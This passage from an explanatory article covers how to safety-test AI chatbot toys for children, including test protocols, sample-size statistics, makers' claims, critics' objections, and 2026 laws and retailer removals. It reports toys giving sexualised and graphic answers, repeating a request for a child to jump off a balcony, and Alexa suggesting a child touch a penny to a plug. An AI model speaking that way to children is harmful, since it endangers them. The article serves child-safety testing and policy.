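4. **Add a realistic room.** Repeat the test with a television on, with other people talking and with the toy across the room or under a blanket.
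5. **Run long sessions.** Some should last an hour or more, and some should resume the next day if the toy remembers earlier conversations.
6. **Break things.** Disconnect the Wi-Fi in the middle of a reply, slow the connection down, interrupt the toy and press the stop button.
7. **Record at the loudspeaker.** Use a separate microphone, then compare the recording with the log in the caregiver's app.
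8. **Judge the replies.** Two people should score them separately, using written rules for the child's age. They should also count the harmless replies that the filter blocked.
9. **Repeat after every change.** This includes changes to the speech recogniser and the instructions as well as to the model.

Step 3 is difficult because nobody should ask a five-year-old to read out questions about knives or self-harm. With their parents' consent, children can instead record harmless sentences and play ordinary games with the toy. Testers can use adult actors or synthetic child voices for the dangerous questions.

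The tester then has to check that the actors standing in for children are realistic, by having them say the same harmless sentences as the children. If the recogniser gets 15% of the children's words wrong but only 4% of the actors', the actors are too easy to understand, and the filter will seem to work better in the test than it does with children. Choosing less clear voices or adding noise can bring the two error rates closer together.

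Testers can repeat questions exactly by playing recordings through a loudspeaker, but a recording can't react to what the toy says. If the toy asks "Which card do you want?", a child would answer, while the recording might go straight on to the matches. A person or a second language model should therefore choose the next recording, at least in the long sessions.

In step 6, the builder should also block the filter while leaving the language model connected. An outside tester usually can't do this, because both run on the company's servers. The toy passes if it plays a stored line and fails if it carries on talking. The builder should try this with several kinds of fault, such as a filter that returns an error, returns nothing or responds ten seconds late.

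A recording made at the loudspeaker shows what a child would have heard, including fragments of a cancelled reply, a frightening tone and speech missing from the transcript. It also shows how long the toy took to answer and how many words it spoke before a filter stopped it. Miko 3 gives parents no transcript, so Common Sense Media worked from recordings of its own sessions. Recording is the better method for every toy, because the companies' transcripts had gaps.

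Running the whole test after every small change would make step 9 expensive. A builder can instead automatically run a short list of past failures and the most dangerous questions after each change, and save the full test for a new model, filter or recogniser. The short list should also run every week, even when nothing seems to have changed, because a supplier may update something without notice. Such an update can affect many toys at once. According to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG found more than 20 that ran on OpenAI's technology.

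### How many replies to test

Rare failures are hard to find. If a toy gives *n* replies and each has a chance *p* of being unsafe, and the failures are independent, then:

chance of at least one unsafe reply = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is unsafe. A child who hears 200 replies in a day then has an 18% chance of hearing at least one unsafe reply:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

This also means that a tester who checks 200 replies has an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong, so an afternoon of testing that turns up no problems is weak evidence that a toy is safe.

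To show that the rate is below a certain level, the tester needs enough clean replies that luck is an unlikely explanation. The usual standard is a 5% chance of being fooled:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

If a toy gives about 30,000 replies in a test and none is unsafe, its true rate of unsafe replies is probably below 1 in 10,000. If one reply is unsafe, the tester needs about 47,000 replies in total to support the same claim.

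At 12 seconds per exchange, testing 30,000 replies takes 100 hours with one toy, or 10 hours with ten toys running side by side. Judging the replies takes longer, so a builder will probably use a language model to pick out suspicious ones for people to check. The model will miss some failures, and if it misses 20%, the tester needs 37,500 replies instead of 30,000. The tester can measure the miss rate by hiding known bad replies among the recordings.

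In practice, unsafe replies aren't independent, because a conversation that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is still unsafe on average, but the failures come in groups of five. The chance that a child hears any of them in 200 replies is about 4%, compared with 18% if failures were independent, but a child who hears one will usually hear several. Clustering also makes the test less informative. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 150,000 replies, spread over many separate conversations rather than collected from one week-long conversation.

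**Hard questions.** The choice of questions matters as much as their number. A toy could give 30,000 good replies about ducks and still tell the next child where the matches are. Dangerous questions need a separate test, which can be much smaller. If the toy handles 300 of them without a failure, its failure rate on such questions is probably below 1%. If children ask one such question in every 100 remarks, these questions lead to an unsafe reply less than once in 10,000 remarks:

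0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This shortcut works only if the 300 questions resemble the ones that children ask. It also leaves out harmless questions that get a dangerous answer, such as the request for a challenge that led Alexa to suggest touching a penny to a plug. Only a large test of ordinary conversation is likely to find such questions.

The same formula gives the number of times to repeat a question after a company says it has fixed a fault. If the toy used to give a bad answer one time in four, 11 good answers in a row are fairly convincing. If it failed one time in 20, the tester needs 59. A single good answer is weak evidence of a repair, because the toy would probably have given a good answer before the repair too.

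Even a rate of 1 unsafe reply in 10,000 may be too high for some kinds of failure. If 50,000 toys each give 200 replies a day, children will hear about 1,000 unsafe replies a day. That might be tolerable if the replies are slightly rude, but not if they encourage self-harm. A builder should set a separate limit for each category of failure. For the worst categories, the builder should rely on prepared replies, because no affordable test can show that a model's own replies are safe enough.

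### What the makers say

Miko told Newsweek that its robot for children aged 5 to 10 beats leading general-purpose models in the company's own child-safety tests. The company also cited its kidSAFE+ COPPA certificate and said PIRG's 2026 report had called its guardrails the most consistent.

PIRG's finding is the best evidence, because PIRG has no reason to flatter a toy company. Still, having the most consistent guardrails of seven toys doesn't show much when two of the others gave explicit answers. The company's own tests would be more convincing if it published the questions and the number of failures. The certificate is relevant to privacy, since COPPA is a law about children's data, but it doesn't show that the robot gives safe answers.

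### Whether any filter is enough for young children

Some critics would object to a talking toy even if it passed every test above, because even a filter that blocks every unsafe sentence would not address their concerns. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay argues that these toys create false trust and friendship and take time away from people and from play with all the senses (Michigan Public, 2025). Common Sense Media says that children aged five and under can't reliably tell AI from real people.

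Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) cites the rule that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". A child playing with a plain teddy bear has to invent both sides of the conversation, but even a well-behaved talking bear supplies one of them.

One argument against a complete ban is that it also removes whatever is useful. Reason Foundation's testimony, *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), calls the bill's approach overly broad and argues that it would deny children potentially beneficial technology and discourage investment. Common Sense Media is much more critical of the toys, but also accepts that they can spark a child's curiosity and make up stories that include the child's own ideas.

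The disagreement is partly about whether the harm comes from what a toy says or from a child's friendship with it. Better filters and larger tests can reduce harmful speech. Evidence on whether the friendship itself does harm would come from following children for months or years and comparing those who have such toys with those who don't. R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher, says the long-term effects may stay unknown until the first children raised with AI companions grow up.

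This uncertainty is a good reason for caution with the youngest children, though it doesn't prove that the toys are harmful. A three-year-old loses little by waiting, because ordinary toys, books and people provide most of what a talking bear is meant to offer. The case for caution is weaker for a ten-year-old practising a language, who has more to gain and can better understand what the device is.

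Builders can address part of the criticism by counting how often the toy calls itself a friend, asks the child to stay or claims to have feelings, and treating those replies as failures. Testing can't resolve the concern about how many hours a child spends with the toy.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers in California and New York have chosen to stop sales for several years rather than set a safety test. California's governor approved Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making or selling any toy that includes a "companion chatbot". The ban runs from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031.

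Which products the ban covers depends on two definitions. A toy is a physical product designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16. A companion chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

A doll with fixed lines seems to fall outside the second definition. A card-game toy that generates a few sentences but remembers nothing and never acts as a friend might also fall outside it, though a company would need legal advice before relying on this. The plush toy with open conversation would almost certainly be illegal to sell.

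The definition of a companion chatbot excludes a stand-alone smart speaker that works as a voice-activated assistant, but only if the speaker neither sustains a relationship nor produces replies likely to cause an emotional response. A speaker that remembers a child's worries and asks about them the next day could lose this exemption. The ban would then apply if the speaker also counted as a toy, for example because the company marketed it for play.

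State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted to stop sales until the toys are "proven safe for kids", according to his office. But the law contains no test that a toy could pass to go on sale early, so a company would have to wait even if its toy had given 30,000 safe replies in testing.

On 24 November 2026, New York's governor signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys. Giella reports that it covers certain toys for children aged 12 and under and takes effect on 22 February 2027. Companies that break it face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* describes an accompanying task force from several state agencies. As introduced, the bill called for an official report on subjects including cybersecurity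 and whether the toys push users to buy subscriptions. Such a report could become the basis for a safety standard.

Other states may follow. A bill in Pennsylvania's House proposes a three-year pause, and consumer advocates are urging more states to ban the toys, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

The United Kingdom is still gathering evidence on toy safety, including chemicals in toys and the risks of AI toys. Its business department and product-safety office invited comments from parents, companies and market regulators from 6 July to 6 October 2026 (欧阳, 2026, *英国完善法规防范人工智能玩具各类风险*, China News Service).

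*UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported on 6 November that officials were looking into a plush bunny for toddlers that had given sexualised answers. It was one of at least 28 chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that, three weeks later, 52 MPs and members of the House of Lords called for such toys to be taken off sale until they are proven safe. One toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony, so a test should include requests to repeat things.

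The European Union's new general toy rules, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, require manufacturers to assess a toy's risks before selling it and treat children's mental health as part of their safety. Most of the regulation applies only from August 2030. Until then, toys fall mainly under a 2009 directive that predates generative AI by more than a decade.

### What retailers require

Shops have acted faster than most governments. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that by 20 November 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG flagged. Three days later, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling any chatbot toys for children.

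Amazon then began removing AI toys from brands it hasn't approved and requiring sellers to meet new safety and privacy rules, according to Constantin's *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (2026). KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Amazon will also stop selling the toys in California once the state's ban begins.

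Tests by PIRG and NBC News led Amazon to remove dozens of toys that the two had identified. NBC found that a plush cat from Contixo would describe historical atrocities, including sexual violence, in graphic detail, as Tangermann (2026) recounts in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*.

Approval by a retailer could become the first widespread proof of safety that toy makers have to provide, but only if the retailer publishes what it tests. Franz told Newsweek that it was unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future, and asked Amazon to make the process transparent and involve experts in child development. Walmart says it blocks connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements. A useful standard from either company would specify the length of the test conversations, the number of replies and what happens after a model update.

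According to Fairplay, the removals missed a few toys, Amazon still sells AI companions marketed to adults, and eBay had not made similar removals by early December. A toy maker could try to avoid Amazon's rule by relabelling a teddy bear as a product for adults.

The brands that Amazon removed from its site include Alilo and GoLabs, whose toys failed PIRG's latest independent test, but also Miko, whose robot had improved and did well.
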